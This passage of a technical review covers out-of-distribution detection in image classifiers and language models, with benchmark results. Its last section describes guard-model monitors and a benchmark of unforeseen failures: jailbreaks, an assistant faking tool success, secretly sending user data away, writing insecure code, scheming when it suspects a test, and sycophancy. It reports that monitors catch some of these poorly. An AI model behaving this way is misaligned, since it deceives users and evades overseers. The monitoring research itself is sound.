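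In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured a similar gap for a perturbation-based detector. The detector switches off different sets of attention heads, the units a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, and records the feature's response as 77 numbers. A linear classifier trained on these numbers with labeled OOD examples separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC between 87% and 100% across 19 settings. Detectors fitted only to ID data usually scored lower, by 2 to 10 points on most near-OOD tests and by 29 points on the hardest, in which the new class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware.

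These results support the claim that ID data can't be used to tell which differences matter, though the loss in performance was usually modest. In 10 of 12 settings, the perturbation-based detector also did worse than a simple density-based one, a plain Mahalanobis distance on the unperturbed features.

Flawed tests can make the problem look worse than it is. On scanned documents, Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 32.6% with memos as the new class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's ID data included them. The detector was therefore right to treat memos as ID. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

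### Why a good density estimate can fail

Even a perfect estimate of the ID density doesn't guarantee good detection. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID and OOD points follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking points by the true ID density means ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger values as more OOD gives 92.1%, the best possible. The density score is worse because it treats values such as −2 as strongly OOD, when they are rare among ID points but far rarer among OOD points.

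Generative models of images can fail much more severely. They learn the distribution of whole images, so their likelihood can be used as a novelty score. Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 9.1% for a diffusion model's likelihood score, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. This means that in about 91% of pairs, the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 99.0%, so house numbers tended to get the higher likelihood regardless of which dataset was ID. One reason is that generative models can respond mostly to patterns among neighboring pixels, and house numbers are visually simple.

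High density also differs from typicality. Take a Gaussian in d dimensions with mean zero and a variance of 1 in every direction. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is highest at the origin. The squared length of a sample is

‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

Each term in the squared length has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the squared length has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With d = 1,000, the squared length is about 1,000, give or take 45, and nearly every sample has a length close to √1000, or 31.6. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times higher than at that length, yet samples practically never fall near there.

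The explanation is volume. The share of samples at length r depends on the density there multiplied by the size of the shell with radius r, which grows as r^(d−1):

share at length r ∝ r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2)

This product peaks at r = √(d−1). In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the radius makes the shell 2⁹⁹⁹ times larger, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 31.6.

A detector that flags only low-density inputs would accept an input at the origin, even though the ID data contain nothing like it. The Mahalanobis detector has this weakness because a feature exactly at a class mean has distance zero. A typicality test would flag inputs whose length is either too small or too large.

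The result of a typicality test depends on which quantity is tested. Under a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the point (1, 1, …, 1) has a typical length of √1000, but the average of its coordinates is 1, more than 31 standard deviations from the expected value. The origin has an atypical length, but its average equals the expected value. In the comparison that Barkley and colleagues reproduce, a typicality test with CIFAR-10 as ID data reached an AUROC of 87.0% on house numbers but only 54.8% on CIFAR-100. The test largely corrected the reversed ranking but did not solve near-OOD detection.

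Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of ten breeds, with the breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the breeds gives each dog breed one hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Ordinary dogs then get much lower likelihoods than ordinary cats, and this difference doesn't help detect an airplane. Li and colleagues, who give a similar example, conclude that a detector needs a representation that keeps the relevant differences and ideally nothing else.

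### Training for tighter clusters

If collapse harms detection, training that tightens the classes should make detection worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, which penalizes the squared distance between each feature and the center of its class. The detector normalized the features, computed a Mahalanobis distance, and combined it with two other signals in a small network. Ray trained that small network on in-distribution images, random noise and a separate sample of house numbers.

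| Measure | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.40% | 93.11% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| AUROC, 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| AUROC, random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average AUROC | 93.66% | 94.83% |

CenterLoss slightly improved classification but worsened detection on all three OOD sets. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix and leave less room to recognize images that fall between classes, but did not test either explanation separately.

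The evidence that CenterLoss harms detection is weak. The comparison used a single random seed, and average AUROC was 1.17 points lower with CenterLoss. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.85 points. The version without CenterLoss beat all five of those runs, but it was run only once. The final score also uses the softmax output and OOD training images, so the drop in AUROC may not come from the density estimate. In another comparison, Ray mistakenly describes an increase in average AUROC from 93.66% to 93.77% as a decline.

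Other results show that tighter classes can help. The contrastive loss that helped Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector tightens classes, but it also pushes different classes apart, which may matter more. On Yang and colleagues' narrow datasets, a network trained with a contrastive loss was slightly better than an ordinary classifier at detecting new classes from the same domain (a nearest-neighbor FPR95 of 61.5% against 64.4%) but worse at detecting inputs from other domains (32.9% against 25.8%).

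### Larger pretrained backbones

The main reply to the "wrong questions" argument is to use a backbone pretrained on varied data instead of a classifier trained only on the ID classes. Such a backbone has to represent many properties that a single classification task would not require. Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 pairings of a backbone with a detection task, 51 in vision and eight in language, without class labels or fine-tuning.

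They compared two detectors. The global Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to all the ID features. ReSCOPED instead examines the shape of the density around each feature:

1. Train a small diffusion model on the ID features. It learns the score s(h), the gradient of the log density of slightly noisy features.
2. For each feature, divide the squared length of the score by the curvature of the log density:

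   T(h) = ‖s(h)‖² / (−Tr ∇s(h))

Tr ∇s(h) is the sum of the rates at which each entry of s changes with the corresponding entry of h. The method estimates the distribution of T over the ID training features and flags new features whose T is unusual.

For the standard Gaussian, s(x) = −x and the curvature term is d, so T = ‖x‖²/d. T is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin, so ReSCOPED is a typicality test and can flag the origin even though the density is highest there. For other distributions, T need not be close to 1 on typical samples, so the third step estimates the usual values of T from the data.

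The table gives AUROC for two model families, at three sizes each. The vision backbones are the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The language backbones are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

| ID data and OOD data | Detector | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Global Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
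| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200 and two near-OOD sets | Global Mahalanobis | 70.7% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-200 and two near-OOD sets | ReSCOPED | 61.4% | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| Supported and unsupported assistant requests | Global Mahalanobis | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| Supported and unsupported assistant requests | ReSCOPED | 85.6% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Movie reviews and other text | Global Mahalanobis | 93.9% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
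| Movie reviews and other text | ReSCOPED | 76.4% | 87.6% | 94.9% |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5 as the backbones grew, with ReSCOPED ahead at the middle size. The gap didn't shrink merely because both scores approached 100%. With the largest backbones, the simpler detector scored slightly higher in all four of the table's comparisons, so ReSCOPED's extra complexity brought no clear benefit there.

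With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the largest DINOv3, close to the results of fine-tuned models. Ren and colleagues had measured 75.0% for the plain Mahalanobis distance on the same pair of datasets. On Balachandran's ResNet-50, the better of two density-based scores reached only 63.5%, although a linear classifier trained with OOD examples reached 95.3%. The backbones and detectors differ between these studies, but the gap is so large that the backbone is probably the main cause.

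Two detectors can agree and still both miss useful information. Li and colleagues tested the giant version of DINOv2 on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. Even the linear oracle had an AUROC error of more than 5 points, and the best of six ordinary detectors did much worse. Using OOD data to select the most useful directions closed much of the gap between the detectors and the oracle, so irrelevant directions remain a problem in very large models.

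### Whether pretraining had covered the new classes

The 94.3% doesn't show how well the detector would handle a kind of object absent from pretraining. CIFAR-10's classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, are new relative to CIFAR-100, but the DINOv3 backbone learned from about 1.7 billion images that almost certainly included many of each.

Li and colleagues found signs that exposure to the OOD classes during pretraining matters. Across 54 ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for the best vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, while their classification accuracy hardly changed. Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. ImageNet-21K also adds variety in general, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having seen the OOD classes.

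Whether this is a flaw depends on what the detector is for. A company that wants to detect photographs outside its classifier's categories benefits from a backbone that already represents cats well. The benchmark result is less relevant to a hospital that wants to detect a disease nobody had described when the backbone was trained.

Yang and colleagues tried to address this concern with medical images, which they regard as unseen by DINOv2. DINOv2's features separated colon tissue from chest X-rays with an FPR95 of 0.1%, so broad pretraining can help with domains it probably did not cover, although X-rays look very different from stained slides. When the OOD images were new classes of colon tissue, the same features gave an FPR95 of 67.4%, compared with 40.0% for a nearest-neighbor detector using features from the network trained on colon tissue.

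## How the methods rank on image benchmarks

Detector rankings, like backbone rankings, change with the test images. They also change with the network, so ranking first in one comparison is weak evidence that a detector will rank first in another.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Published results for new detectors used to be hard to compare because researchers chose their own networks, test images and tuning procedures. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to standardize these choices. It covers about 40 methods, including some that retrain the network, and four classification tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 photographs from 980 other categories. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O. A second setting also counts corrupted and restyled images of the known classes as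 ID, and every current method has trouble with it.

The table gives AUROC for some of the post-hoc detectors, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 90.3% |
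| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH ranked first of the 19 post-hoc detectors tested on ImageNet, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but 16th of 20 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbor score ranked first on that CIFAR-10 test and 15th on ImageNet. On ImageNet, ODIN ranked tenth for near-OOD images and tied with energy for ninth for far-OOD images. GradNorm ranked 13th for near-OOD images and sixth for far-OOD images, and the plain Mahalanobis distance ranked 17th for both.

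On ImageNet, the methods differ mostly on far-OOD images. ASH beat MSP by 10.5 points on those images but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD images. These figures come from a single ResNet-50 trained in the standard way, the network on which researchers developed many of the detectors.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and training data fixed and varied only the training method. Of their 56 ResNet-50 networks, 15 used adversarial training, 22 used various kinds of data augmentation, seven used contrastive or self-supervised learning, and ten used newer training recipes aimed at high accuracy. The other two were the original ResNet-50 and a network with random, untrained filters. The eight OOD test sets were the five from OpenOOD, two sets of digits and clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

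Each detector's mean rank is its rank among 21 detectors by average AUROC on each network, averaged over the networks. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), followed by GRAM at 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The intervals overlap, so the order of these two is uncertain. ASH, fDBD and NNGuide, which combines energy with similarity to the nearest training features, were also near the top. ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance were not in this group, and GradNorm was one of the weaker detectors.

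ODIN may have been at a disadvantage because the search for its settings covered only two perturbation sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028. It left out zero, which had worked best when Huang, Geng and Li tested ODIN on ImageNet. The mean ranks also depend on the choice of networks. More than a quarter of the 56 networks were adversarially trained, a much larger share than among the classifiers people normally use.

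SCALE has a good average, but its results vary widely between networks. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did their best, or nearly their best, on the original ResNet-50. The next table shows how ReAct's FPR95 on iNaturalist changed as training became more elaborate. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix trains it on images with a patch pasted in from another. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with further regularization.

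| Training | Classification accuracy | Largest logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct made about half as many errors as the largest logit on the original network, but more errors than the largest logit with TorchVision 2. ReAct depends on OOD images producing a few unusually large activations, and this pattern faded as the training changed. TorchVision 2 gave shorter feature vectors that varied less, with over a hundred times as many entries close to zero. Krumpl and colleagues searched for a suitable clipping limit instead of using the published default, so an outdated limit probably doesn't explain the decline.

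TorchVision 2 produced the most accurate classifier of the 56, but its AUROC, averaged over all detectors and test sets, was the second lowest at 74.3%. Across the networks, detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly, though this decline is a weak trend (rank correlation −0.08). Some augmentations help detection. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of one image, raised accuracy to 77.6% and gave the highest average AUROC, 89.7%. Zhang and colleagues had found that AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, a larger gain than MSP's 1.5 points. Reshaping methods can therefore benefit from a changed training recipe if it preserves the activation pattern they use.

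Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) explained 34%, the network alone 10% and the detector alone 7%. The interaction between network and detector, which is what remains after allowing for some detectors being better on average and some networks being easier on average, explained 21%. That is three times the detector's own share, so matching a detector to the network mattered more than picking the detector with the best average. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors did poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

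### GRAM and fDBD

GRAM and fDBD were steadier across networks than the reshaping methods. Their average AUROC was 1.7 points lower for GRAM and 2.2 points lower for fDBD on the other networks than on the original ResNet-50.

GRAM looks at which activations occur together, at many layers. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. If F is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

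G = FFᵀ

An entry of G is large when its two channels are active in the same places. GRAM records each entry's smallest and largest values over the training images of each class. For a new image, it adds up how far each entry falls outside its range for the predicted class, relative to the nearest limit. It also uses versions of G computed from powers of the activations.

Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to orange fur, with activations of (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 1) at three positions. Their entry in G is 1×2 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 4. If training images of tigers gave values from 3 to 10, this entry adds nothing to the score. A value of 1 would add (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Two images can have equally confident predictions and similar last-layer features but differ in which channels activate together. GRAM is a density-based detector in the broad sense, because it compares internal signals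 with their range in the training data.

fDBD measures how far the feature h lies from the boundaries between the predicted class c and the other classes. At the boundary with class j, the two logits are equal. Moving h straight toward that boundary closes the gap between the logits at a rate of ‖w_c − w_j‖, where w_c and w_j are the output weights of the two classes, so the distance is

d_j = (z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖

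The detector averages these distances over all other classes and, in its standard form, divides the average by the distance from h to the mean training feature. If that mean is at the origin and the output layer has no bias terms, doubling h doubles both quantities and leaves the score unchanged. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the stability of both detectors to their weaker dependence on the absolute size of activations.

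GRAM's second place conflicts with OpenOOD's results, where it ranked 16th of 19, with an AUROC of 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the original method more closely and includes intermediate layers. They also tested on digits, clothing and synthetic faults, which can often be easier to detect from early layers than from the last one. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

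### Correctly classified and misclassified images

The ranking also depends on which ID images are used. MSP had a slightly higher AUROC than the nearest-neighbor score on correctly classified ID images (90.72% vs. 89.13%), but a much lower one on misclassified ID images (67.70% vs. 83.96%).

The AUROC over all ID images is the average of these two figures, weighted by the share of images in each group. For a network with 76% accuracy, it comes to about

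MSP: 0.76 × 90.72% + 0.24 × 67.70% = 85.2%

Nearest neighbors: 0.76 × 89.13% + 0.24 × 83.96% = 87.9%

If the four figures stayed the same, MSP would overtake the nearest-neighbor score only at an accuracy above 91%, which none of the 56 networks reached. A benchmark with many ambiguous ID images therefore favors distance-based scores, even if those scores are no better at detecting new classes.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

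Most OOD test sets come from a different source than the ID images, so a detector can succeed by responding to differences in style or image quality. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by taking their OOD images from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabeled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator helped settle disagreements.

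They identified 655 images as definitely showing something outside the thousand classes. Another 962 contained a known class, and the remaining 980 were too ambiguous to use. The 655 images cover 522 kinds of object, and over half are close relatives of the class in their original label, such as a tayra that ImageNet had labeled a weasel.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight supervised networks. None of the detectors perturbs the input, so ODIN is not included. GradNorm and GRAM are also missing. The table gives FPR95 for some of the detectors on five of the networks. EVA02 is a large vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with a more modern design than ResNet.

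| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B/16 | EVA02 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 70.8% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| ReAct | 96.9% | 71.1% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| SCALE | 86.3% | 77.7% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 72.5% |
| ASH | 86.4% | 95.9% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| DICE | 88.4% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 91.5% | 81.4% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
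| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 79.7% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 70.7% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

On the two networks where neither form of Mahalanobis++ was best, the relative version was within 2.3 points of the best detector. The normalization was important, since the plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 93.0% on DINOv3, barely better than the 95% that random scores would give. Reshaping methods were the weakest group, mainly because of ASH and DICE. ReAct came within two points of the best detector on EVA02, as did SCALE on ViT-B/16.

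Even in the best result, the detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. Testing 22 more classifiers did not produce a lower figure. On EVA02, the best detector had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images.

Part of this difficulty may come from ImageNet's training data, which probably contains mistakes like those in the validation set. If they occur at the same rate, about 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images show objects from outside the thousand classes, and the weasel images that the detector learned to treat as normal may include some tayras. Accepting a new tayra would then be correct for the training distribution, although wrong by the class definitions.

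Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which match images with text. Their detector compared each image with a list of names and scored it by how much of the total similarity was to ImageNet classes rather than to other objects. The average FPR95 was 58.6% when GPT-5.4 suggested the names of the other objects, and 13.8% when the list contained the correct names of the 522 new kinds of object. The models could then separate most of the images, so the images are not inherently too similar to tell apart, but a real user would not know the correct names in advance.

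### Why the two studies rank reshaping differently

SCALE, a reshaping method, came first in one study, but reshaping methods were the weakest group in the other. At least three differences between the studies contribute to this disagreement.

The first is the architecture. ResNet-50 applies ReLU before averaging its final activations, so every entry of h is zero or positive. The final features of transformers and ConvNeXt can be negative, which undermines the calculation in SCALE and ASH. SCALE's factor depends on the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest. This ratio measures how concentrated the activations are only when none is negative. With activations of 3, 2, −2 and −2.5, the total is 0.5 and the top two sum to 5, so the ratio is 0.1 and mostly reflects the negative entries. In a small test by Krumpl and colleagues on four ViT-B/16 networks, the reshaping methods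 did much worse than on ResNet-50, while the nearest-neighbor score, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM performed comparatively well.

Training affects the results even when the architecture is the same. The ResNet-50 in Rozumnyi and colleagues' study was trained with A1, one of the ten high-accuracy recipes that Krumpl and colleagues had tested. On that network, ReAct's FPR95 was 96.9%, slightly worse than random. SCALE and ASH, which usually beat MSP, only did about as well as MSP there.

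The third difference is how hard the OOD images are. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the methods by their average over eight test sets, only two of which were near-OOD. In OpenOOD, most of reshaping's advantage over MSP came on far-OOD images, and Fi-ImageNet-1k has none.

The studies also compared different methods. Krumpl and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, the strongest family on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test GRAM. Neither study ran SCALE on the original ResNet-50 with the 655 new images, a test that would help separate the effect of training from that of difficulty.

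### Industrial photographs

Nearly all of these results come from photographs collected from the internet. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead uses images from a food-sorting machine, which photographs objects as they fall in front of a plain blue background. The dataset contains 3.1 million images in 444 classes. Depending on the task, the classifiers had to distinguish seven classes of almond, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, or 324 kinds of food.

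Near-OOD images showed other food products, and far-OOD images showed objects such as glass, stones and cigarette butts. Extreme-OOD images were ordinary photographs from four public datasets. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the four tasks and two architectures, a ResNet-18 and a small transformer.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
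| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 36.9% | 20.4% | 23.7% |
| ODIN | 47.7% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| ReAct | 60.5% | 47.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| GradNorm | 73.7% | 69.3% | 56.2% | 60.2% |

GRAM was the best of the 22 detectors on every kind of OOD data. By average FPR95, the plain Mahalanobis distance ranked sixth, ODIN seventh and GradNorm 20th. The reshaping methods did little better than energy. Energy accepted more than half of the extreme-OOD images, so a classifier for wheat or almonds often treated a landscape or an animal as one of its products. Yang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in networks trained on narrow domains.

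ODIN did far better than energy and MSP here, one of the more favorable results for an input-perturbation method. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the perturbation, because ODIN also changes the temperature. ODIN's settings were tuned with images from six non-food classes, which resemble the far-OOD test data.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the uniform background and small variation between images give the training features a more regular structure, which suits detectors that compare features. ImageNet photographs vary much more, and researchers developed many reshaping methods on ImageNet. This explanation fits the results, but the networks also differ from those in the ImageNet studies. The best method also varied by dataset in the medical tests of CAPS.

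Even GRAM would be difficult to rely on in a factory. A sorting machine that discards 5% of good products is too wasteful, so Krumpl and colleagues also report the share of OOD images accepted when the detector keeps 99% of ID images. At that setting, GRAM accepted 54.6% of near-OOD images. Some of its errors are also hard to explain by visual similarity. In the almond task, at the usual 95% setting, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

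### How tuning and selection inflate results

Tuning on OOD images and flaws in the test images may have inflated ODIN's early results. ODIN did very well on the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of OpenOOD because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect. With other test sets and separate validation images, ODIN did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, by 5.2 points of AUROC on near-OOD images and 2.8 on far-OOD ones. The networks also differ, so tuning and artifacts don't entirely explain the reversal.

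The original Mahalanobis detector, tuned in a similar way, had an AUROC of 99.1% on house numbers, but its performance dropped even more in OpenOOD. The multi-layer version there averaged 73.9% on four far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, including house numbers, and 60.4% on near-OOD images. The simpler last-layer version did better on both, at 89.7% and 84.2%. Extra layers gave the detector more settings to fit, but the benefit did not carry over to new OOD data.

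Separate validation images reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the study of 56 ResNet-50 networks, Krumpl and colleagues fitted the detectors' statistics to ID data. However, they tuned eight of the 21 detectors, including ODIN, ReAct and SCALE, on a validation set with both ID and OOD images. MSP and GRAM had nothing to tune. A user without OOD images to tune on might therefore see a smaller advantage for SCALE.

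Choosing the best of many detectors after seeing the test results has a similar effect, even if nobody tunes any of them. With n OOD images and a true acceptance rate of p, the standard error of a measured FPR95 is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 1.9 points for p = 0.65 and the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k. If 21 detectors were equally good and their errors were independent, the top-scoring one would appear about 3.6 points better than it is. The detectors were all tested on the same images, so their errors are not independent and the effect is probably smaller. But the best two detectors on each network differed by less than three points, so these tests can't reliably show which is better.

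Mistakes in the test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. Many popular OOD sets for ImageNet contain objects that belong to ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 of these sets with smaller samples from which people had removed such images. With the best detector for each set on EVA02, average FPR95 fell from 22.6% on the original sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On a set of species photographs, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%, so more than half of the apparent errors on that set may have come from mistakes in the benchmark.

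## Detecting unusual inputs and outputs in language models

A language model has no list of classes against which people can check an input, as they can check a photograph against ImageNet's thousand classes. At each step the model produces a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and low confidence often means only that the sentence could continue in several ways. The network also computes an activation vector for every token in the text at every layer, so a detector has to choose among these vectors or combine them.

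It is also unclear what counts as in-distribution. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, note that a large model's training data are broad and often secret, and that training has several phases with different data. A model has probably been trained on Swahili, insecure code and stories about lying assistants before anyone tests a detector on them. Researchers therefore choose the in-distribution data themselves, such as the movie reviews that Barkley and colleagues used with ReSCOPED, or a set of conversations judged safe.

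A guard model is a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, so it has only two classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new input to each class and flags inputs that are far from both.

### Unusual text and unsafe text

Detectors for language models are usually meant to catch harmful requests or misbehavior, so they use novelty as a proxy for harm, whereas an image detector only has to recognize that an object is new. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defend this proxy in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that harmful prompts must depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a detector needs only examples of safe text. Their detector, T3, uses three separate text encoders to describe each prompt by its nearest neighbors among safe prompts, then estimates how typical that description is.

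On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, T3 had an AUROC of 99.4%. However, the safe examples were instructions written for chatbots, so a detector could do well just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. T3 did much worse on harmful text that looks more like an ordinary request. The better of its two versions reached 72.8% on BeaverTails, a collection of requests for harmful content, and 67.9% on XSTest, a set of short questions designed to expose overcautious models.

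Ganguly and colleagues also applied several detectors used on images to the output of one text encoder. ReAct scored below 50% on five of six toxicity datasets, and the relative Mahalanobis distance scored between 56% and 65%. ReAct was developed for image classifiers and clips their few large activations, which a text encoder may not produce.

### The Misalignment Out Of Distribution benchmark

Testing a guard model on unforeseen failures is difficult because its developers have usually trained it on every failure they know about. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), provides 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe and a larger set of general instructions.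 The labeled conversations start from prompts in an existing dataset. One language model wrote responses with different levels of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were.

The benchmark then tests seven kinds of failure that the training data leave out:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training;
- deception about missing tools, where the assistant invents a tool or reports success after an error;
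- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to a third party;
- insecure code in answers to programming questions;
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans around it;
- extreme sycophancy, where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully;
- controlling responses, where the assistant tries to direct the user's life.

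In the last three, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the responses are new. To check whether any of the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of that data for each one. It usually reported a match in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of these matches were false positives.

The measure is recall, the share of bad conversations that a monitor flags, at a threshold that flags 1% of safe ID conversations. This threshold is stricter than the one used for FPR95, which flags 5% of ID inputs, and it suits a service that handles many harmless conversations.

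Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two OOD scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to the guard model's activations on safe conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict safe conversations, so unfamiliar ones should have higher perplexity. They added each OOD score to the guard model's score:

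S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The chosen λ was the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so the choice used no examples of the seven held-out failures. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
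| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
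| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

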